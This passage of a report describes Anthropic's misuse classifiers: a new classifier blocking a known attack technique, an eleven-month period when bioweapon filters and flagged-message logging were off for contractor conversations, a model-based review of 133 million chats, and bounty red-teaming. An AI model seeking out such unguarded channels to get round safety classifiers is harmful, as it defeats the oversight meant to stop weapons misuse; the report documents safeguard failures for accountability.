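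Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available again by July 1. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though Anthropic already knew the technique when it built the classifier.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

The classifiers protect only the traffic that passes through them. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any of the conversations in which outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the gap, using a report that Anthropic published in August. About 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages,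 so Anthropic's usual reviews could not detect the problem.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. The review therefore found little sign of misuse, although a language model searching 133 million exchanges can miss some cases.

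Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the classifiers were still off for this traffic, rated the risk of its models helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed the classifiers among the protections behind that rating. The bounties could not have revealed the gap, because participants attacked systems with the classifiers running.
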